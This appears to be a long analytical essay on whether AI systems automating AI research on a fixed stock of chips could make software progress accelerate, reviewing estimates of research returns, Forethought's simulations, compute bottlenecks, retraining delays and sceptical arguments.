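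The sceptical essay on algorithmic progress reaches a similar split by rough guesswork. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while Karpathy's nanochat program matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to tuning code for the chips and 8 to better data. By this estimate, software, including better data, cut the cost about 100-fold, far less than the 700-fold fall in training time that Cunningham and colleagues credit to algorithms.

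*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the essay, estimates larger algorithmic gains. It compares three families of models on a test of everyday reasoning and finds a gain of more than tenfold without distillation or machine-written data. But better filtering of ordinary text is still a possible cause. The reply also attributes a twofold gain to the Muon optimiser alone, whereas Wen and colleagues measured at most a 1.4-fold gain over a well-tuned alternative.

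Progress through data would suit a self-improving system in some ways. According to Patel and Han, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could do much of this work by training networks on different datasets and comparing the results. The laboratory's chips could run 13 million experiments of 10¹⁹ operations each in a year. The main difficulty is that the best data for such small networks may not be the best for large ones.

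The laboratory would have to generate any machine-written text on the same chips it uses for training. Generating 10 trillion tokens of training text with its 100-billion-weight network would take 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a third as many as the training run. Later runs could reuse the text, so it might be worth the compute if the successor learned something new from it. Patel and Han did not test whether it would. The supply of human writing is limited, and hiring experts to write more would make the laboratory dependent on outside labour.

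Distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one, can make the gains from better software look bigger than they are. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took only 3% of the teacher's training compute, but somebody had to train the teacher first, so the two together took 103%. Distillation is an excellent way to make a copy of a capable model that needs less compute, but it does not by itself give the laboratory a model better than its best one.

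### Less compute for training, more for research

Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes post-training and that many of the models used considerably less. The laboratory's 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months. Our World in Data lists an estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

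Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Outside researchers who relied on them for recent models will have credited compute with gains that came from software, so their estimates of software progress may be too low. His account fits Epoch AI's observation that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent designs alone do not easily explain that improvement, and Epoch AI considers better data the more likely cause.

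Kaplan's post includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, the error that a network makes in predicting text before post-training. Such a record can't by itself separate the effect of better software from that of more compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years, but either could be responsible. Pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model learns in post-training.

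Compute for experiments grew throughout this period, so none of this is evidence of progress with a fixed total stock of chips. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and OpenAI's projected spending on research compute nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that software progress needs both researchers with ideas and compute to test them. The measured rates of three to ten times a year therefore come from companies that could test more ideas, or test them at a larger scale, every year. A laboratory limited to 10,000 chips could expand its testing this way only by making each experiment more efficient.

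## When each improvement speeds up the next

A laboratory that can't buy more chips can still add researchers if its researchers are AI systems. If a better design halves the compute each one needs, the same 10,000 chips can run twice as many. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much harder the next improvement is to find.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an imaginary laboratory that has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress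 speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

### The condition on fixed hardware

The general rule depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If S is efficiency and I is all the research done so far, then S = Iʳ in suitable units. On fixed hardware, with AI systems doing all the research:

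1. To double S, the laboratory must multiply I by 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
3. By then the chips run twice as many AI researchers, because their number rises in step with S.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. With an r of 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. With an r of 1.2, each takes about 0.89 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the total times are:

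| Total improvement | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 9.9 months | 5 months | 4.0 months |
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 4.5 years | 10 months | 6.3 months |
| Millionfold (20 doublings) | 91 years | 20 months | 8.3 months |

With an r of 1.2, the total time never exceeds 9.2 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means efficiency would become infinite within 9.2 months. That is impossible on a fixed computer, so r has to fall as software nears its limits. The search model with a power-law tail gave the same condition in another form, since r is one divided by the exponent α.

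The table also shows that fully automating AI research does not by itself make progress accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues argue that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better ones. Replacing people with a large number of fast AI researchers raises the pace once, and r determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down. Even with an r of 0.7, at which progress slows, the laboratory's software improves 32-fold in about ten months, and anyone who saw only those months could easily mistake the process for an explosion. Forethought compares the 32-fold improvement, very roughly, to a year of recent progress from hardware, spending and software combined.

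### Estimating r from past research

Forethought's idea is to estimate r before AI does all the research, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast human research effort grew. Most of its figures come from researchers at Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error, per unit of data | 1.6 |
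| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, which, of the fields that have a full analysis, is the closest to modern AI. That estimate measures effort by the number of researchers in the field. It ranges from 0.8, at which each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, to 2.4, at which each takes a third less time, so progress could slow down or speed up. Forethought calculated a separate figure itself by dividing a typical 28% yearly gain in efficiency by 7% yearly growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, but advises treating it with great caution.

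Erdil and colleagues explain why such estimates are fragile. They use a law of growth from the economist Charles Jones,

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

where A is efficiency and I is now the current research effort, not the total so far. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much a larger effort speeds up progress at a given moment, and θ is a constant. In this law r equals λ/β. The difficulty is deciding what to count as effort. For chess programs, it could be the few people working on the best ones or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The smaller group can grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and that makes r look lower. Anyone who counts only people also misses the growth in compute for experiments. Erdil and colleagues found that in many cases no measure of effort significantly improved the fit to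 the data, so the data could not even confirm that more research brought faster progress.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden started from the image-recognition figure in their later work for Forethought and adjusted it step by step:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable, not just more numerous | 2.8 |
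| Gains after pretraining, such as scaffolds and prompting | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No larger hardware on which to find new kinds of design | 1.7 |
| Developers will have used up many of the easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the starting figure is a direct measurement of r. The deduction for hardware scale also draws on data. OpenAI tracked a fixed level of performance in image recognition and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, whereas Epoch AI found that it doubled every nine months. The two upward adjustments together almost triple r. Without them, the same proportional deductions would reduce 1.4 to about 0.4, and progress would slow from the start. Doubling r for greater capability is reasonable in principle, since one excellent researcher can be worth more than two average ones, but it rests on small machine-learning experiments and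 studies of human productivity. Forethought's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

### A simulation of the first year

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what happens after AI takes over the research. They assumed that 30 equally capable AI copies replace each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute stays fixed. In the simulations, software progress is at first 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a middle value of 8.

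After that, progress speeds up or slows down more gently than in the simple formula. The simulation assumes that doubling AI labour raises the pace by only about 23%, because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way and share the same compute for experiments. With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, compared with 89% in the simple formula. The simulation also lowers r steadily to zero as software approaches its estimated ceiling. An r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in doublings, so progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

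Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from their ranges:

| Progress at recent rates | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds its main result to a 60% chance that three or more years of overall AI progress fit into one. It attributes half of overall progress to software, so software alone would have to make at least six years of software progress in that year.

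Most of that 60% does not depend on acceleration. Even at a constant pace, an initial speed-up of six or more would produce three years of progress in one year, and under Forethought's assumptions the chance of such a speed-up is also about 60%. Ten years of progress in one year would require a speed-up of at least 20. The chance of that is 17%, almost the same as in the simulation. Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. Without it, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be about 21% instead of 41%.

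The result for one year is therefore no more reliable than the estimate of the initial speed-up, and nobody has observed a situation like the one it describes. Part of the evidence is a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Other methods gave speed-ups in software progress of 15, 21 and 28 times, and Forethought chose 8 to be cautious. It acknowledges that the results are "significantly influenced by guesswork and subjective judgement" and has little confidence in the specific numbers.

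A simulation built on guesses can still be useful, because it shows what the guesses imply and critics can substitute their own. But percentages calculated from guessed ranges look more precise than they are. In another version of the simulation, automation arrives gradually over five years, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%. Forethought attributes the rise to the more generous values it used for r and the ceiling in that version, not to the gradual arrival.

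### Three links in the loop

Forethought's simple rule assumes that research labour rises in step with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and look at each link in the loop separately. In their model, progress accelerates without more compute or people if

returns to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. One factor is r, the returns to research. The product of the other two is the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. If effort rises in proportion to efficiency, that product is 1, and the condition becomes Forethought's r > 1. If doubling efficiency raised research effort by only 41%, the product would be 0.5, and r would have to exceed 2.

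Cunningham and colleagues give rough values for two of the three factors:

- **Returns to research: 1.** They take the older estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and assume that research effort triples too, based on growth in staff and in compute for experiments.
- **Capability's response to efficiency: about 6.5.** This comes from how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises with training compute. Doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same.

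There is almost no direct evidence for the remaining factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The answer is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

They estimate that the figure has actually been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but meeting the condition would have required about a twelvefold gain. At 9%, doubling efficiency raises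 research effort by about 48%. With an r of 1 and no other growth in inputs, each doubling would then take about 1.35 times as long as the last.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers engineers' work, which is only part of research. If labour accounts for half of research effort and compute for experiments stays fixed, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles the effort, and the per-point figure falls to about 4%.

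The threshold is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency rises tenfold a year across all stages of training. At that rate, and with the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, so a figure of 9% would be enough for acceleration. The calibration is therefore only weak evidence that AI progress is still below the threshold.

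Cunningham and colleagues expect research effort to respond more and more strongly to gains in capability. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. This probably strengthens the response, but it also means research effort may be growing faster than the calibration assumes, which would lower the estimate of r.

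Another way to estimate this link is from spending. If a company divides its budget well, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how well greater capability substitutes for more copies. Older studies put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. No company has published its spending share, but it would have to be between about half and all of the research budget for the response to reach 15% per point.

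When the stock of chips is fixed, there is a second loop, in which improvements let the same chips run more copies of a model. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the two loops add up, so together they can cause acceleration even if neither could alone. They think the second loop is currently weak, because the agents in METR's speedrun study found few further improvements after spending a few thousand dollars.

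These conditions leave out the money that better AI earns, which companies can spend on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the research loop. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity, growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, within six years. A laboratory that can't buy chips would lack the economic loop.

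### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

The elasticities may change, so progress may accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts when AI improves only some parts of training.

In the earlier example, two necessary processes each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. When that one becomes ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 55% of its original level. Another tenfold improvement lowers it only to 50.5%. At the start, a 1% gain in the improvable process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%, but after the first tenfold improvement, the same gain adds only about 0.09%. The loop weakens by the same proportion, even if the AI is as good at finding improvements as before. A spurt can also end because the improvable process reaches its own limit, as kernels do. If AI later learns to improve the other process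 too, another spurt can follow.

AI may also get better at improving algorithms without getting equally better at other work, because the loop needs only the abilities that help AI research. A system could advance rapidly in programming, mathematics and games, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly in medicine or management, where progress depends on data that the laboratory doesn't have. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, but economic growth might not. This gap might not last, because a narrow system could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

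### The sceptical case

Many sceptics start from evidence that keeping up the pace of progress takes more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, found this pattern by comparing research effort with results in farming, medicine, computer chips and the US economy as a whole. Doubling chip density every two years, for example, required 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

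The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* treats this as a serious problem for forecasts in which research progress speeds up further research. It also presents a reply from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still accelerate if the returns to finding ideas diminish slowly enough.

The chip figures support that reply. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of about 5. Research productivity can therefore fall sharply even when r is far above 1. It falls whenever constant progress needs more researchers, but a self-improving system on fixed hardware gets more researchers with every gain in efficiency. For the US economy as a whole, however, the same method gives an r of only about 0.3, and the estimates of α that Kortum reported for industry imply an r below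 0.1.

The disagreement is therefore about whether AI software resembles chips or the wider economy, and for how long. Most estimates of r for software fall between those for chips and the economy. But they come from periods when compute was growing quickly, so r is probably lower with a fixed stock of chips.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the stronger claim, that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, rests on growth assumptions that lack enough support. An online *Summary* of the paper describes his objection to Bostrom, who suggested that recalcitrance, a system's resistance to improvement, could fall as the system became more powerful. Bostrom reasoned as if intelligence had doubled every 18 months along with hardware. Thorstad replies that hardware improved exponentially for 50 years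 while the intelligence it produced grew far more slowly, so recalcitrance has been rising. Doubling every 18 months for 50 years would have made machines about ten billion times as intelligent, which is hard to believe in any ordinary sense of the word.

Thorstad's objection is strong against Bostrom's argument but weaker against the condition for acceleration, which does not require intelligence to grow as fast as hardware. On the ECI, each doubling of training compute adds about the same number of points, so exponential growth in compute raises the score only at a steady rate, much as Thorstad describes. Assuming an r of 1, progress can still accelerate if each point makes research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues note that the choice of capability scale does not affect this condition, because it changes two of the elasticities in opposite directions and leaves their product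 the same.

This reply shows that diminishing returns are compatible with acceleration, but not that the acceleration would last. For software to improve a millionfold at an increasing pace, r would have to stay above 1 through 20 doublings. Estimates from past data can't establish that, and in Forethought's own simulation r usually falls below 1 well before the ceiling.

### Delays between rounds

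All the total times in the first table assume that an improvement helps with further research as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, the laboratory first has to test it, train a new system and put that system to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies the effect of this delay using a number similar to the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

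R = χa / σ.

Here, *a* is how much a small gain in AI capability would raise later research productivity before any losses. The factor χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from round to round if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

In this model, the delay limits how fast improvements can amplify one another but does not affect whether they do. However much research the laboratory does between rounds, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of about R per round. With an R of 1.5 and six months between rounds, the limit is 2.25-fold a year. If the only delay were the laboratory's 17-day training run, 21 rounds would fit in a year and the limit would be about 5,000-fold. An improvement found in an afternoon may therefore speed up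 research very little for months.

The laboratory can shorten the delay by giving up some capability. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, the results changed by no more than two percentage points. However, this version assumes training can always get shorter as progress speeds up, and the simulation leaves out pauses for safety checks and legal review. Long tests or human reviews would set a minimum time between rounds that more efficient training could not reduce.

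Burtsev also distinguishes fast progress from progress that amplifies itself. In his basic model, more people or compute speed up research without changing R, so a rapid rise in benchmark scores does not show that R is above 1. A system with R just above 1 may also look the same at first as one with R just below 1. He illustrates this with scenarios that use invented values and a half-year delay. Without feedback from AI to research, capability reaches two chosen milestones after 24 and 96 years. With weak feedback, R never reaches 1, but the second milestone still arrives 22 years earlier. With stronger feedback, R rises above 1 for a while and falls back before the first milestone, which still arrives after about 13 years instead of 24.

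R may also be higher for a whole field than for any one laboratory. Burtsev shows that improvements can amplify one another across several laboratories that share discoveries, even if R is below 1 in each. Most estimates of r also come from fields in which researchers could build on one another's work. A laboratory that kept its discoveries secret and could not use anyone else's might need far more research for each doubling than those estimates suggest.

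## Whether a fixed supply of chips stops the process

More researchers produce more ideas, but testing those ideas takes chips. A laboratory with 10,000 chips can double the number of its AI researchers by making them twice as efficient, but it can't double the hardware for their experiments. Sceptics therefore expect each extra researcher to add less than the one before, because more of them will be waiting for a free chip. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement will probably take more tests than the last. Progress would speed up at first, then level off, and finally slow down.

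### The production function and its ceilings

Economists describe bottlenecks of this kind with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

For AI research, the symbols mean:

- Y is the pace of software progress, as a multiple of today's;
- K is the compute available for research, also as a multiple of today's;
- L is research labour, human or AI, on the same scale;
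- a is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and labour has the remaining weight;
- ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At 1 they are interchangeable, and at very negative values the scarcer input sets the pace.

With a fixed stock of chips, K stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y can never exceed a^(1/ρ). With equal weights (a = 0.5), the pace of research rises as follows:

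| ρ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Unlimited labour therefore speeds research up by a factor of at most 32 if ρ is −0.2, and at most 2 if ρ is −1. The speedup has no ceiling if ρ is 0 or above.

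Researchers at Epoch AI who doubt that software alone can drive an intelligence explosion used a figure from US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. According to Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. These values imply ceilings of about 2 to 100.

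Research continues after it reaches a ceiling on its speed, but progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose the returns to research, r, are 1.2. As long as research effort grows in step with efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.89 times as long as the last. Once extra labour adds nothing, each doubling takes about 1.8 times as long as the last.

Progress may fail to accelerate even without a ceiling. At a ρ of 0 with equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the labour raises research effort by only 41%, so r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Compute may well have more than half the weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If spending reflects the true weights, r has to exceed 3. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan,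 Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI, all well below 3.

### What the spending of four companies shows

Manufacturing is a doubtful guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to measure substitution at AI companies directly. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should have responded by buying much more compute per employee.

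The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures this response as the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. There is a ceiling if σ is below 1 (ρ is negative), but not if σ is above 1 (ρ is positive).

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. Using raw compute gave 2.58, which means labour and compute can easily replace each other. Using the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models, gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

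The two answers differ because operations got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive, since models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. When buyers spend a larger share on something that is getting cheaper, they are using it to replace other things, but if it is getting more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

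The data can't show which unit is right. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. However, the estimate based on experiments uses worse data. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data could not show a company running more or fewer of them.

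The estimate for raw compute is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. An estimate below 1 implies a ceiling, which for 0.89 is roughly 300 with equal weights, although they describe the two results as similar. The margin of error includes 1, at which there is no ceiling.

### How companies divide their compute

The assumption that research uses a third as much compute as training looks far too low if training means the final runs of released models. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's split for 2024, starting from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on "training" and $1 billion on research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for 2024, and added the two amounts because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. It then estimated the cost of the final runs.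 For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip). For the other models, it estimated the number of training operations and what they would cost.

The final runs used about a tenth of the total compute, so everything else used roughly nine times as much. An error of this size in Whitfill and Wu's ratio would not bias their estimates if it were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

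OpenAI's 9.6% share for final training runs covers one company in one year and could be an exception. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the calculation for both in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Leaving out MiniMax's video models nearly halves its share. These percentages measure spending rather than operations, and chips tend to stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Besides experiments, the rest of the money paid for generating training data and for models that the companies never released.

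All three companies could have trained larger models but chose to use most of their compute for exploration, so they evidently value it highly, as the objection requires. But a company that uses most of its compute for exploration also gains the most from exploring more cleverly. If knowledge can replace experiments, companies that copy the leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few for a conclusion. None of the three had a fixed supply of chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

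In a laboratory that can't buy more chips, AI researchers and their experiments compete for the same hardware. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection for a company with automated research, allocates 35% of compute to experiments, 20% to generating training data and only 5–10% to running the AI researchers. Chan and colleagues count about 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. At that rate, even 5% of the laboratory's chips could do the work of about 170,000 people, if its 100-billion-weight network were good enough. If these researchers shared all the other chips equally, each would have only about 7 × 10²⁰ operations a year for experiments, or roughly 0.01% of a standard training run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, leaves the best division of compute between these uses to future work.

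### Ways around the shortage of tests

Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck but doubts that it would early on. He argues that figures from manufacturing exaggerate the problem. They come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could raise it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Over long periods, businesses reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful, and fast AI researchers might do so in days. He also finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up today's progress by less than tenfold. This last point is a judgement, though an informed one, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low limit on the speed-up.

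He also points to specific ways researchers could use less compute, such as running smaller experiments and extrapolating. Chan and colleagues agree that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs and might learn to do it better. Extrapolation works better for predicting how a known design will behave as it grows than for finding new designs, because the benefit of many changes depends on scale. One advantage of a fixed chip supply is that training runs stop growing, so what a laboratory learns at full scale this year should still hold next year.

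AI systems doing research could also choose their experiments better, design them more carefully and stop failures early. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the company's best one instead of its average one. But choosing experiments better can only eliminate failures. If one large experiment in ten succeeds, perfect choices would yield ten times as many successes from the same chips. To go beyond tenfold, the systems would have to propose ideas that bring larger gains when they work.

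Davidson's most important argument is that experiments, not compute, are the scarce input. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so experiments can grow along with labour even though the supply of chips is fixed. Sceptics reply that progress depends on the number of experiments near the frontier. If each of these uses 1% of the laboratory's yearly compute, or about a fifth of a standard training run, the laboratory can run at most 100 a year, however efficient its software becomes. After efficiency doubles, it could run 200 experiments at the old level of capability, but it would learn less from them about the more capable systems it now wants to build.

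Davidson replies that if this argument were right, software progress would have slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier tests fell sharply, yet software progress did not slow. This is good evidence that the number of such tests does not by itself set the pace of progress. It is weaker evidence about a fixed stock of chips, because total compute grew throughout the decade and researchers could run more small and medium-sized experiments every year.

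The last way around a fixed supply of chips is to improve AI without large training experiments, through better scaffolds, prompts, data or further training of an existing model. In the production function, a shortage of either input limits all progress. Davidson thinks it is more accurate to picture several routes, only one of which has to work. The objection succeeds only if every route eventually requires large experiments, while his reply holds only if at least one route avoids them and does not run out of improvements. Searches for better scaffolds, such as ELITE's, avoid large experiments but may run out of improvements.

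He mentions a more extreme possibility, that an unlimited number of AI researchers could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running experiments. Labour can therefore replace compute in principle, but this would not help a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because the AI researchers would be doing the arithmetic on those same chips, far less efficiently than if the chips ran the network directly.

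Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. If efficiency now triples each year, that increase equals about ten and a half years of progress at today's pace. A ceiling of 32 would allow this, at least until ideas get much harder to find, but a ceiling of 5.7 would not. If efficiency is already rising tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the increase equals five years of progress, slightly below even the lower ceiling. Chan and colleagues, who include several researchers at leading AI companies, call the evidence on compute "mixed" and say more data is necessary.

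### Time that extra researchers cannot save

Training also takes calendar time. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another. Chan and colleagues report that the largest runs can last three months or more, and Epoch AI found that the length of leading runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

This growth can't continue for long, as Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) explained in *The longest training run*. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start training now or wait for better chips and software. Beyond a certain run length, starting later produces a better model. In a simple version, if hardware and software together improve at a continuous rate of g a year, the best length for a run is 1/g years. Epoch AI assumes that software improves threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln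 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. If recent trends continued, developers would reach that limit around 2027.

With a fixed supply of chips, only software improves, and the best length for a training run is about 11 months. If software progress became ten times as fast, the best length would drop to about a month. A laboratory would therefore choose short runs during rapid self-improvement, even though each would use fewer operations. The running example's 17-day run is already short enough.

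Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a spreadsheet model to estimate how much retraining delays the process. If the first training run lasts 100 days, retraining makes the whole process take about three times as long, and more than ten months except under very extreme assumptions. If it lasts 30 days, the process takes about twice as long, and more than seven months. Retraining therefore slows the acceleration a good deal but doesn't prevent it. The laboratory could also keep training one model instead of starting again, though Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far that can go.

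*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) applies the same point to research as a whole. Extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't make any one experiment finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. Trammell compares this to a robot factory, where no number of extra engineers could double productivity in ten minutes.

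He calls the tools and methods for working side by side "parallelization technology", and finds that the outcome depends on how fast it improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual condition on r still determines whether progress accelerates. If it improves more slowly, but faster than the technology being developed, progress accelerates more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate but does not make growth accelerate indefinitely. Copies of an AI are easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and records instantly. But they tend to have the same biases, so a large team may keep pursuing the same ideas.

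### Experiments that could settle the matter

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that further analysis of old data would add little, and proposed experiments instead:

- measure how much software progress comes from better data;
- give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much progress they make;
- test whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones.

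Testing at the largest scale would itself take as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

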